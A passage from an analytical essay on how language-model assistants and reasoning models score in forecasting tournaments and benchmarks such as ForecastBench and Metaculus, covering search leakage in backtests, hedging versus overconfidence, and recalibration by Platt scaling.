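The models in these matched comparisons have at most a few hundred billion parameters, and most are far smaller, because the leading companies don't release the base versions of their best models. The assistants in the studies that favour base models were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't search for news, reason before answering or state a probability in words, all of which assistants can do when forecasting real events.

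## How assistants and reasoning models score in tournaments and benchmarks

Assistants and reasoning models have made hundreds of thousands of scored forecasts of real events. The scores show how accurate a base model would have to be to compete. They also give some indication of whether current systems lose points through poor calibration, which a base model might avoid, or through poor discrimination, which it would probably share.

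### The first large test of assistants

The early results were poor. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested 14 instruction-tuned models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites and prediction markets. Given only the question, most of the models scored about 0.25 or worse, no better than answering 50 percent every time. The best, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, while the human crowd scored 0.149. The table of these scores is titled "Baseline performance of pre-trained models", but every model in it was an assistant, not a base model.

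Halawi and colleagues then built a system that searches for news, summarises the articles, has assistants reason about the question several times and averages the resulting probabilities. It scored 0.179. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30 and 70 percent, the system did as well as the crowd (0.238 against 0.240), although neither did much better than always forecasting 50 percent. The crowd's lead therefore came from questions on which it was confident, where the system either had less information or kept its forecasts closer to 50 percent.

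### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, issues 500 questions every two weeks, half from markets and half from datasets. A model released in 2026 can't be scored live on questions that people answered in 2024, and raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier questions. The Institute therefore subtracts from each Brier score an estimate of how hard the question was, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

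For a market question, the difficulty estimate is the squared error of the market's price. If the market is at 80 percent and the event happens, the question's difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90 percent has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. Any negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model splits each score into one part for the forecaster and another for the question. A question counts as hard if forecasters who usually do well did badly on it.

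Since March 2026 the Institute has converted the results to a "Brier Index", on which 50 corresponds to always saying 50 percent and 100 is perfect. For market questions, it is

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{\bar a + C}\right)$$

where $\bar a$ is the forecaster's average adjusted score and $C$ is the average difficulty of all the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the calculation for superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In August 2026 their $\bar a$ was −0.0173 and $C$ was 0.0769, which gives an index of 75.6.

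The benchmark has two main leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard ranks models as their developers supply them, without news, extra training or other tools. Its name does not refer to base models. The Tournament leaderboard allows any method, and most of its leading entries are systems that search for information and combine several models. A preliminary list ranks new entries only on dataset questions until they have been in the benchmark for 50 days.

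In October 2025, superforecasters led the Tournament leaderboard with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the original GPT-4 scored 0.131. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute responded to Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction 41 percent of the time. For submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. Cassi's system was also the first named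 entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By August, according to Dominus, it had an index of 76.6 on those questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that a 2026 system is being compared with predictions the superforecasters made once, in July 2024. The superforecasters also hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that they received their questions in large batches, with little time for each.

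The Institute warns that its statistical method for comparing forecasts from 2024 with current ones becomes less reliable with time. This is a serious weakness for dataset questions. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison depends on a chain of other models that answered both sets. The comparison is more direct for market questions, because every forecaster's score is relative to the market. It assumes only that markets were about as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. On those, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100.

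The data can't answer the objection about teamwork, and the superforecasters might well have done better under their usual conditions. The comparison may also disadvantage the models. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. This applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several models.

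Some of the published gaps are hard to interpret. In April 2026, Good Judgment converted index scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50 percent larger. But the index depends on $C$, which rose by 37 percent in four months as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over those months, although their forecasts did not change. With the August value of $C$ and the same two adjusted scores, the AI's error would have been 33 percent larger.

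The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. No results seem to be public yet, so the claim of parity is still based on the 2024 forecasts.

### How much the market price contributes

Tournament entrants can see the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due, and repeating it is a good strategy. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment asks whether the leading systems do more than repeat the price.

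Dominus tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison slightly favors the market, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price entrants saw. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the older price would have an index of 70.9, the "copier line". About three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were at or below it.

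Cassi's system and the superforecasters were well above the line, and both beat the due-date price in tests without the correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Even so, simply copying the market price can't explain Cassi's score. The objection about copying also applies to the superforecasters, who saw the market price too, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36 percent was "about right".

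Ordinary assistants forecast much better when the prompt includes the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is little better than always forecasting 50 percent. Most of the skill these assistants show on market questions therefore comes from the market. A base model could also copy the price from its prompt, so a matched comparison that included the price would mainly test copying.

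Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. According to its own explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market put it in the low 90s. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because a forecast of 100 percent would have been right more than nine times in ten even if the market's probability was exactly correct.

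### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a competition that avoids two of the problems Good Judgment complained about. It chooses professional forecasters for their past accuracy, and they answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time. The professionals can read and discuss each other's forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 season, in which ten professionals had three days for each of 99 scored questions. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

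Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It does the same for the professionals, then scores the bot team on each question by

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. This is the difference between the teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. Zero means equal performance. In the table, which includes the latest results from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the third column converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

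| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to professionals' | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

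Until mid-2025 the professionals were clearly ahead of the bots. The bots' apparent decline over the first four seasons may be noise, since the questions changed every quarter and the margins of error were about 10 points. Their improvement after that is much too large to be noise.

The lack of a significant difference between the teams in the summer doesn't prove they were equally good. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places in a combined ranking, down from nine in the spring. The questions resolve within months, so the results provide little evidence about long-range forecasts.

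Bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public, in August 2026. De Neufville (2026) reported this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and described a change of mind, having argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters forecasting bots. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

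The strongest bots run on recent reasoning models. All of the top ten bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Metaculus also ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt but different language models. The prompt instructs the model to play a professional forecaster at a job interview, describe how the question could resolve either way, and finish with a percentage. These instructions suit an assistant much better than a base model.

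### Do reasoning models forecast better?

The Metaculus bots provide the cleanest test of whether reasoning helps. In eight pairs, one bot used a standard version of a model and the other used a higher-reasoning version. The higher-reasoning bot did better in all eight. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen about once in 256 trials, but the pairs aren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, extra reasoning raised the average score by 6.8 points, which corresponds to about 7 percent more probability on what happened.

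This shows that more reasoning helps a model that developers have trained to reason. It doesn't show that training a model to reason makes it a better forecaster, which requires a comparison between differently trained models. Janna Lu's study, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, includes two useful comparisons. Lu gave 12 models 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024, each with up to 30 short summaries of news articles, and took the median of five forecasts. These are the Brier scores for four of the models:

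| Model | Type | Direct question | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-reasoning | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.195 | 0.245 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 0.180 | 0.269 |

OpenAI's reasoning model was better than its non-reasoning model by 0.019, but DeepSeek's was worse by 0.015. DeepSeek's pair is the closer comparison because both models were made from the same base model. The differences are modest relative to standard errors of about 0.01, though both were in the same direction on another 130 questions. On this evidence, reasoning training can help forecasting but doesn't reliably do so.

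The story prompt asked for a script in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the question on the date it resolves. Lu had to emphasise in the prompt that the two are never wrong, because models otherwise sometimes wrote scripts in which the forecasters regretted a failed prediction. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the story than with a direct question. This is much better evidence than Pham and Cunningham's Oscars test, but it doesn't test Sune's proposal to count outcomes in a base model's stories, because assistants wrote these scripts.

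The study also compares expert forecasters' median score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's mean score, 0.135, and reports that the experts were far ahead. A median ignores the size of the worst misses, which contribute most of a Brier score. The experts' mean was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered in the main set, and 0.122 on 41 questions in the second set, where o3 scored 0.138. The experts and the models answered different numbers of questions, so these figures don't establish who was better, but they rule out a gap as large as the paper describes.

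*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) compared GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from 2025, but its reported Brier scores can't be right. Without news, GPT-5 has the best reported average, about 0.23, and the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 has by far the worst, about 0.39. GPT-4.1's reported score on geopolitics is 0.40, even though it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. If its probabilities agreed with its answers, each correct answer could add at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the average couldn't exceed 0.34.

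The likely cause is the prompt's answer format, which was "YES" or "NO" followed by a confidence from 0 to 1. The scoring formula treats that number as the probability of yes. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "NO" with a confidence of 0.85, apparently meaning that it is 85 percent sure of no. In another, a model answers "NO" with 0.34, which makes more sense as a 34 percent chance of yes. When the first kind of answer is scored, a 15 percent chance of yes is counted as 85 percent, so a good forecast gets a terrible score.

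The accuracy figures don't have this problem, and they show no advantage for reasoning. Without news, GPT-4.1 was right on 66 percent of the questions and the other three models on about 63 percent. News summaries improved forecasts on some topics and worsened them on others. One model correctly predicted that applications to MATS, a research training programme, would open in March, then changed its answer after being given articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS.

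### Newer models without news

Li and colleagues (2026) tested the models' own knowledge by giving them only the wording of Polymarket questions. The four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the base rate's 0.216, and newer versions did no better than older ones. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, which could easily be due to chance, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, which was probably not due to chance. However, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.024 better than the 7-billion-parameter version.

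Sonnet 4.6 even had an unfair advantage, because its training text might have included the answers to some questions. Li and colleagues count every question that resolved after June 2025 as later than the models' training data, but about 480 of Sonnet 4.6's questions resolved before its stated cutoff of January 2026.

This is consistent with the rapid progress on Metaculus, where bots read the news. Many of the Polymarket questions concern sports, cryptocurrency prices and the weather, which may be hard to predict without recent information. The correlation between the Claude models' squared errors averaged 0.75 on the later questions, which suggests that the models fell back on similar guesses. A base model tested in this way would lack the same information, and better post-training or calibration could help only a little.

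### Leakage in backtests

Adding news to a backtest risks including some from after the forecast date. The choice of simulated forecast dates can also reveal information about the outcome. For example, the question "Will a rocket launch before May?" closes early only if the launch happens, so spacing the forecast dates between the question's opening and its resolution would provide clues about whether it did. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by spacing the dates between the opening and the scheduled close.

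Search engines are harder to control. To measure the problem, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) selected 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026 for *ForecastGym* and recorded every two days what four search services returned for them. For 60 questions that had since resolved, they repeated some of the searches with date filters meant to exclude anything published after the forecast date. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from both the original and the filtered results.

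| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but stated | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded live, from Tavily | 10% | 0.224 |
| Repeated later with a date filter, from Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Repeated later with a date filter, from Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Repeated later with a date filter, from Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10 percent for live results is mostly either outcomes that were already clear or false alarms by the language model used to check for leakage. The filters fail because web pages change and many have no date. For example, a sports site may replace a match preview with the final score but keep the original date. A score of 0.080 would look superhuman to anyone who didn't know about the leak, since the market's final prices before the cutoff scored 0.176 on the full set of questions.

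Every model trailed the market when given only the live search results. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.217, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.218 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.244. Without any search results, all of them did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent. Tao and colleagues had removed questions on which the market was below 10 or above 90 percent, so the remaining questions were harder than a typical set. For the forecasts that trailed the market by the most, they attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to errors in interpreting the results the models had.

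In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) got a better result for AI from a backtest that controls leakage more tightly than a date filter does. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered 287 questions as if it were 1 July 2026. They could search an archive of pages captured before that date and live web pages that a separate language model had screened for later information. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored close to the market price. The archive, which can't contain later news, provided about four-fifths of the improvement from searching, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of that improvement. However, 54 questions are too few to show that the models match the market, and the team could see the outcomes when it wrote some of the questions.

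Research was important in both studies. In the second, the models that read the most pages per question improved the most, while accuracy without search was a poor predictor of how much a model would gain from it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools but read less than one page per question and finished fourth. Assistants can decide what to look up, while a base model depends on someone else to do this. Assistants therefore have an advantage in forecasting tournaments that is unrelated to how well they estimate probabilities.

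### The score a base model would have to beat

None of these tournaments or benchmarks compares a base model with the assistant made from it, so they can't show which forecasts better. They do give an idea of how much a model's score would improve with better calibration.

Li and colleagues split the Brier score of a Claude Opus model into its components. On the later questions, reliability was 0.012, discrimination 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, giving a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would lower the score to 0.181. A perfectly calibrated base model would match the assistant's score if its discrimination were 0.022, about two-thirds of the assistant's, and would score worse if its discrimination were lower. Recalibrating the assistant on past outcomes could provide some of the same improvement without a base model.

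With news, the shortfall is even more concentrated in discrimination. Tao and colleagues found that the average forecast of their four main models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination. Averaging may have hidden miscalibration in individual models. For example, when Claude Sonnet 5 gave probabilities near 5 percent, the events happened 38 percent of the time.

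Wang and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the models' Brier scores were close, at about 0.173 and 0.181. With 287 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of 0.05 or 0.06 by chance. Astra's calibration is therefore hard to distinguish from perfect, while Opus 5.5 has a real calibration problem that recalibration might reduce. Astra had extensive post-training, so post-training evidently doesn't have to leave an assistant badly calibrated about real events, at least when it can search for news and state its probability as a number.

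A base model could still have an advantage in discrimination if post-training has scrambled the order of an assistant's forecasts, as it did in some of the psychology experiments. To test this, a researcher would need to give both models in a matched pair the same evidence, without the market price. The researcher could put the search results that Tao and colleagues recorded into both prompts, provided that both models' training data ends before the questions opened on 14 September 2026.

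## Hedging toward 50 percent, overconfidence and recalibration

Some critics think assistants hedge, giving probabilities nearer to 50 percent than their information warrants, while others think assistants are overconfident. Both are calibration errors, which people expect base models to avoid. But a rule fitted to past outcomes can often correct these errors, and then it matters less which model was better calibrated originally.

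### Hedging and ignorance look alike

A forecaster who stays near 50 percent may be timid or may not know much. On the ten questions of the opening section, one forecaster said 60 percent on five questions, three of which resolved yes, and 0 on the other five, for a Brier score of 0.12. A hedger with the same information who said 55 percent on the first five and 30 percent on the rest would score 0.166. The whole increase comes from the reliability term, which rises from 0 to 0.046. Discrimination stays at 0.09 because the hedger still separates the same two groups of questions. Recalibration could therefore bring the hedger's score back to 0.12, but it would not improve the score of a forecaster who says 30 percent on all ten questions.

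Forecasts near 50 percent are therefore poor evidence of hedging. It is better evidence if events forecast at 30 percent happen much less than 30 percent of the time, and events forecast at 70 percent happen much more than 70 percent of the time.

The best-known claim of hedging concerns GPT-4, which Schoenegger and Park (2023, *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*) entered in a three-month Metaculus tournament with 843 participants. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster and consider base rates, and on some questions it included the crowd's current forecast. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the crowd's median forecast scored 0.07. GPT-4 was on the right side of 50 percent on 16 questions and the crowd on 22. GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50 percent.

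Schoenegger and Park wondered whether learning from human feedback had pushed GPT-4's forecasts toward 50 percent. The forecasts varied less than the crowd's, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points compared with 29, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47). Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented on dynomight's post that the distribution looked "tuned to be mealy-mouthed", with a hump at 60 percent.

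The published averages allow a more direct check. Suppose someone moves every forecast $k$ times as far from 50 percent as it was. The Brier score becomes

$$\text{BS}(k) = 0.25 - km + k^2v$$

where $v$ is the average squared distance from 0.5, and $m$ is the average distance in the direction of what happened, counted as negative when the forecast was on the wrong side. The best value is $k = m/2v$, which would be well above 1 for a hedger. The figures for GPT-4 imply that $v$ is about 0.048 and $m$ about 0.098, so $k$ is about 1.0. For the human crowd, $k$ is about 1.45. GPT-4 was therefore about as bold as its knowledge justified, and it was the crowd that hedged. With 23 questions this is a rough estimate, but it gives no support to the idea that timidity caused GPT-4's poor score.

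### The Metaculus bots of 2024

In the third quarter of 2024, professionals on Metaculus were willing to forecast below 2 percent or above 90, while the bots stayed closer to 50. Gwern suggested that the bots did this because tuned models lose calibration, and that base models such as the original GPT-3 or the base version of Llama 3 405B ought to be better calibrated. Metaculus replied that it was still reviewing the winners' documentation and had not yet found anyone who claimed to have used a base model, so the tournament couldn't test Gwern's suggestion.

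The suggestion also needs a different mechanism from the one described earlier, in which preference training pushes token probabilities *away* from 50 percent. Assistants might still have learned to write cautious percentages because raters may prefer them, but the bots' results don't show this. Events that the bots gave a 29 percent chance happened 12 percent of the time, which is consistent with either hedging or a general tendency to overestimate the chance of yes.

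In the next quarter, the best bot, built by the software engineer Phil Godzin, again made less extreme forecasts than the professionals. The lowest fifth of its forecasts averaged 7 percent and the highest fifth 76 percent, compared with 2 and 87 percent for the professionals. But Metaculus found that both were well calibrated, so the bot's forecasts were roughly as extreme as its information justified.

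The professionals won because they discriminated better. Their average forecast was 44 points higher on questions that resolved yes than on those that resolved no, and the bot's was 26 points higher. That gap alone wouldn't prove ignorance, because hedging shrinks it too. In the ten-question example, hedging cuts it from 43 points to 18. For a calibrated forecaster, however, the gap equals the share of the uncertainty term that discrimination removes:

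$$\text{BS} = \bar o(1-\bar o)\,(1-D)$$

Here $D$ is the gap as a fraction. About a third of the questions resolved yes, so these gaps imply Brier scores of roughly 0.16 for the bot and 0.12 for the professionals.

Some gaps in the bot's information are easy to see. When asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, it forecast 3 percent. It had put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when the correct figure was $3.6 trillion. The professionals had the correct figure and forecast 72 percent. Nvidia was not the most valuable company at the end of the year, so the bot got the better score by luck.

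Godzin's design could also have made the forecasts moderate. The prompt told the models that they had been overconfident in the past. The bot then collected eight forecasts from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest. These steps would probably keep the forecasts away from 0 and 100 percent even if post-training had no such effect.

### Overconfidence on prediction-market questions

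In dynomight's Manifold test, GPT-4 answered exactly 50 percent on 11 of the 24 sample questions printed in the post. The questions themselves may explain some of this apparent hedging. Two of the 11 read, in full, "stonk" and "test question", for which 50 percent is hard to fault, and a commenter, LeBleu, pointed out that many of the others concern private plans and in-jokes that nobody outside a small circle could predict. When GPT-4 did move away from 50 percent, it tended to move too far. Events it put at 80 percent happened only 60 to 75 percent of the time, and events it put at 20 percent happened correspondingly more often than predicted.

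*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much worse overconfidence in newer models. Its benchmark, KalshiBench, has 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, all of which closed in October and November 2025. Forty percent resolved yes, so always forecasting the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.24. Of five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.433 with a calibration error of 0.395, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

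The result for GPT-5.2 is almost certainly an artefact of the prompt. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The prompt ended with the advice that a model that is 70 percent confident should be correct about 70 percent of the time, which invites it to give its confidence in its own answer. The paper's tables show how many models did so:

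| Model | Answers of "no" | Numbers below 50 | Accuracy | Average confidence | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 69% | 74% | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 64% | 74% | 0.339 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 67% | 79% | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 66% | 82% | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 65% | 80% | 0.433 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. The scoring evidently made the same mistake as in Karkar and Chopra's study and counted strong confidence in "no" as a high chance of yes. Judging from the error rates Nel reports at different confidence levels, treating GPT-5.2's numbers as confidence in its answers would bring its Brier score to roughly 0.25. Only Claude followed the instruction fairly consistently. The other three models sometimes gave the chance of yes and sometimes their confidence in the answer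 they had chosen. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how each model interpreted the request.

Some overconfidence remains after the correction. The table's average confidence counts a stated 20 as 80 percent confidence in no, so it is valid under either reading, and it is higher than accuracy for every model. When the models were more than 90 percent confident, they were wrong between 15 and 32 percent of the time. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 12 to 16 points for the three models that Nel lists as reasoning models, by 9 for DeepSeek and by under 5 for Claude. This is a weaker version of Nel's finding about reasoning, and reasoning may not be the cause, because the models come from different developers.

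By contrast, *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o-mini's calibration error on three of four sets of forecasting questions, and the average across all four fell from 0.197 to 0.168. This test covered a single model and measured the effect of prompting for reasoning, not of reasoning training.

### How one model can hedge and be overconfident

Whether a forecast is hedged depends on how often such events happen, so the same probability can be hedged for one kind of question and overconfident for another. Suppose a model assigns a 20 percent chance of yes to each of 100 questions. Half are about formal treaties, and 5 percent of those resolve yes. The other half are about sports upsets, and 35 percent of those resolve yes. The model's forecasts are too close to 50 percent for treaties and too far from it for upsets, but its overall calibration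 looks perfect because 20 of the 100 questions resolve yes.

This sort of variation is common. In dynomight's test, GPT-4 was well calibrated on sports and very poorly calibrated on questions about people's personal lives. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on temperature questions. But the main version of Murphy's system answers the temperature questions with a simple statistical estimator, so dynomight's test is better evidence about a single language model.

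Results are also mixed because models tend to forecast 50 percent when they have no relevant information. If 30 percent of a site's questions resolve yes, this default is too high, and it adds a cluster of forecasts in the middle regardless of how the model handles other questions. A histogram of these forecasts suggests excessive caution, while the calibration plot shows overconfidence near 0 and 100 percent.

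Averaging several runs pulls forecasts toward 50 percent, so a forecasting system can hedge even when each run is overconfident. A finding about a tournament bot may therefore not apply to the model it uses, let alone to that model's base model.

### Platt scaling

The usual method of recalibration is Platt scaling. It converts a forecast $p$ to log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and converts the result back:

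$$\hat p = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With $b = 0$, a slope $a$ above 1 corrects hedging by moving forecasts away from 50 percent, and a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving them toward 50 percent. The shift $b$ corrects a lean toward yes or no. People usually choose $a$ and $b$ to give the best log score on questions that have already resolved. For the hedger on the ten questions, a slope of 4.8 and a shift of −0.55 change 55 percent to 60 percent and 30 percent to 1 percent, which brings the Brier score back to 0.12.

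Some forecasters fix the slope in advance at $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.73), with no shift. This avoids overfitting but assumes that the forecasts are hedged. The table shows both approaches for three forecasters on the ten questions. The fitted rules use the answers to those same questions, so they show the best possible result, not what to expect on new questions.

| Forecasts | Brier score | After fixed slope of √3 | After fitted rule |
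|---|---|---|---|
| 55% on five, 30% on five (hedged) | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.12 |
| 30% on all ten (uninformed) | 0.21 | 0.223 | 0.21 |
| 90% on five, 0% on five (overconfident) | 0.165 | 0.192 | 0.12 |

Stretching forecasts away from 50 percent helps the forecaster that hedges and harms the other two. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUC.

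### Measured gains

The results on real questions are mostly positive but modest. Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 and improved their average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the web and combines ten forecasts for each question. On one ForecastBench round, a fixed slope of $\sqrt 3$ lowered the system's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, mostly by moving forecasts between 20 and 40 percent and between 60 and 80 percent.

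Fitting the slope on other questions from the same round did slightly better, at 0.1071. Fitting it on a different dataset gave only about half the gain, with a score of 0.1104. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, did worse than Platt scaling in both cases and gained almost nothing when fitted on the other dataset. More flexible rules need to be fitted on more outcomes, from questions more like the ones they will be used to correct.

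The superforecasters' median forecasts needed much the same correction, improving most with a slope of 1.72. Superforecasters are human, so a need to stretch forecasts away from 50 percent is not a sign of damage from post-training. It is common in forecasts that combine several opinions, because people or model runs with different pieces of evidence would be more confident if they could pool that evidence.

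A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same fixed slope to a GPT-5.1 system with web search. On nearly 1,600 ForecastBench questions, it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while moving the forecasts slightly toward 50 percent improved the score by about 1 percent. The forecasts were evidently not hedged, so a rule that had helped an earlier system made them overconfident.

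Yuan, Alur and colleagues got a much larger improvement, to 0.1375, by training a small model to revise the forecasts. The model's input was GPT-5.1's probabilities and written reasoning on a group of related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by 1 percent and by 5 percent. Without the reasoning, the improvement fell from 9.3 percent to 2.7 percent. Unlike Platt scaling, this kind of correction can reorder forecasts and so improve discrimination, because it uses information that the probability alone doesn't contain.

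### Separate rules for separate questions, and caps

A single rule can't fix the model that says 20 percent about both treaties and upsets, because it must turn every 20 percent into the same number. A rule that knows the type of question can turn one into 5 percent and the other into 35, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0225. Fitting each type separately takes a lot of data, however. Murphy's compromise is hierarchical Platt scaling:

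$$\hat p = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b + \delta_s\big)$$

All sources share the slope and the main shift, and each source $s$ has its own extra shift $\delta_s$. The fitting procedure penalises large values of $\delta_s$, so the recalibration for a source with few resolved questions stays close to the common rule.

The gain was larger when the original forecasts were worse. With typical base rates in its prompt but no search or other tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of about 0.231 on dataset questions. Ordinary Platt scaling lowered that only to 0.228, while the hierarchical version lowered it to 0.186. For Murphy's full system, which can search and look up data, the hierarchical version lowered the score from about 0.145 to 0.141, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the weaker forecaster's improvement probably came from fitting each source's base rate, which the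 full system could estimate without recalibration.

Some bot makers also cap their forecasts, for example by never going below 3 percent or above 97. Under the log score, a cap does little harm if the extreme forecasts are accurate, and can help more if they are overconfident. Suppose a bot forecasts 1 percent and the cap raises it to 3. If such events happen 1 percent of the time, the cap worsens the average score by 0.009 per question. If they happen 5 percent of the time, because the bot sometimes misreads a question or relies on an outdated article, the cap improves the average score by 0.036. Under the Brier score, both effects are only about a thousandth of a point or less.

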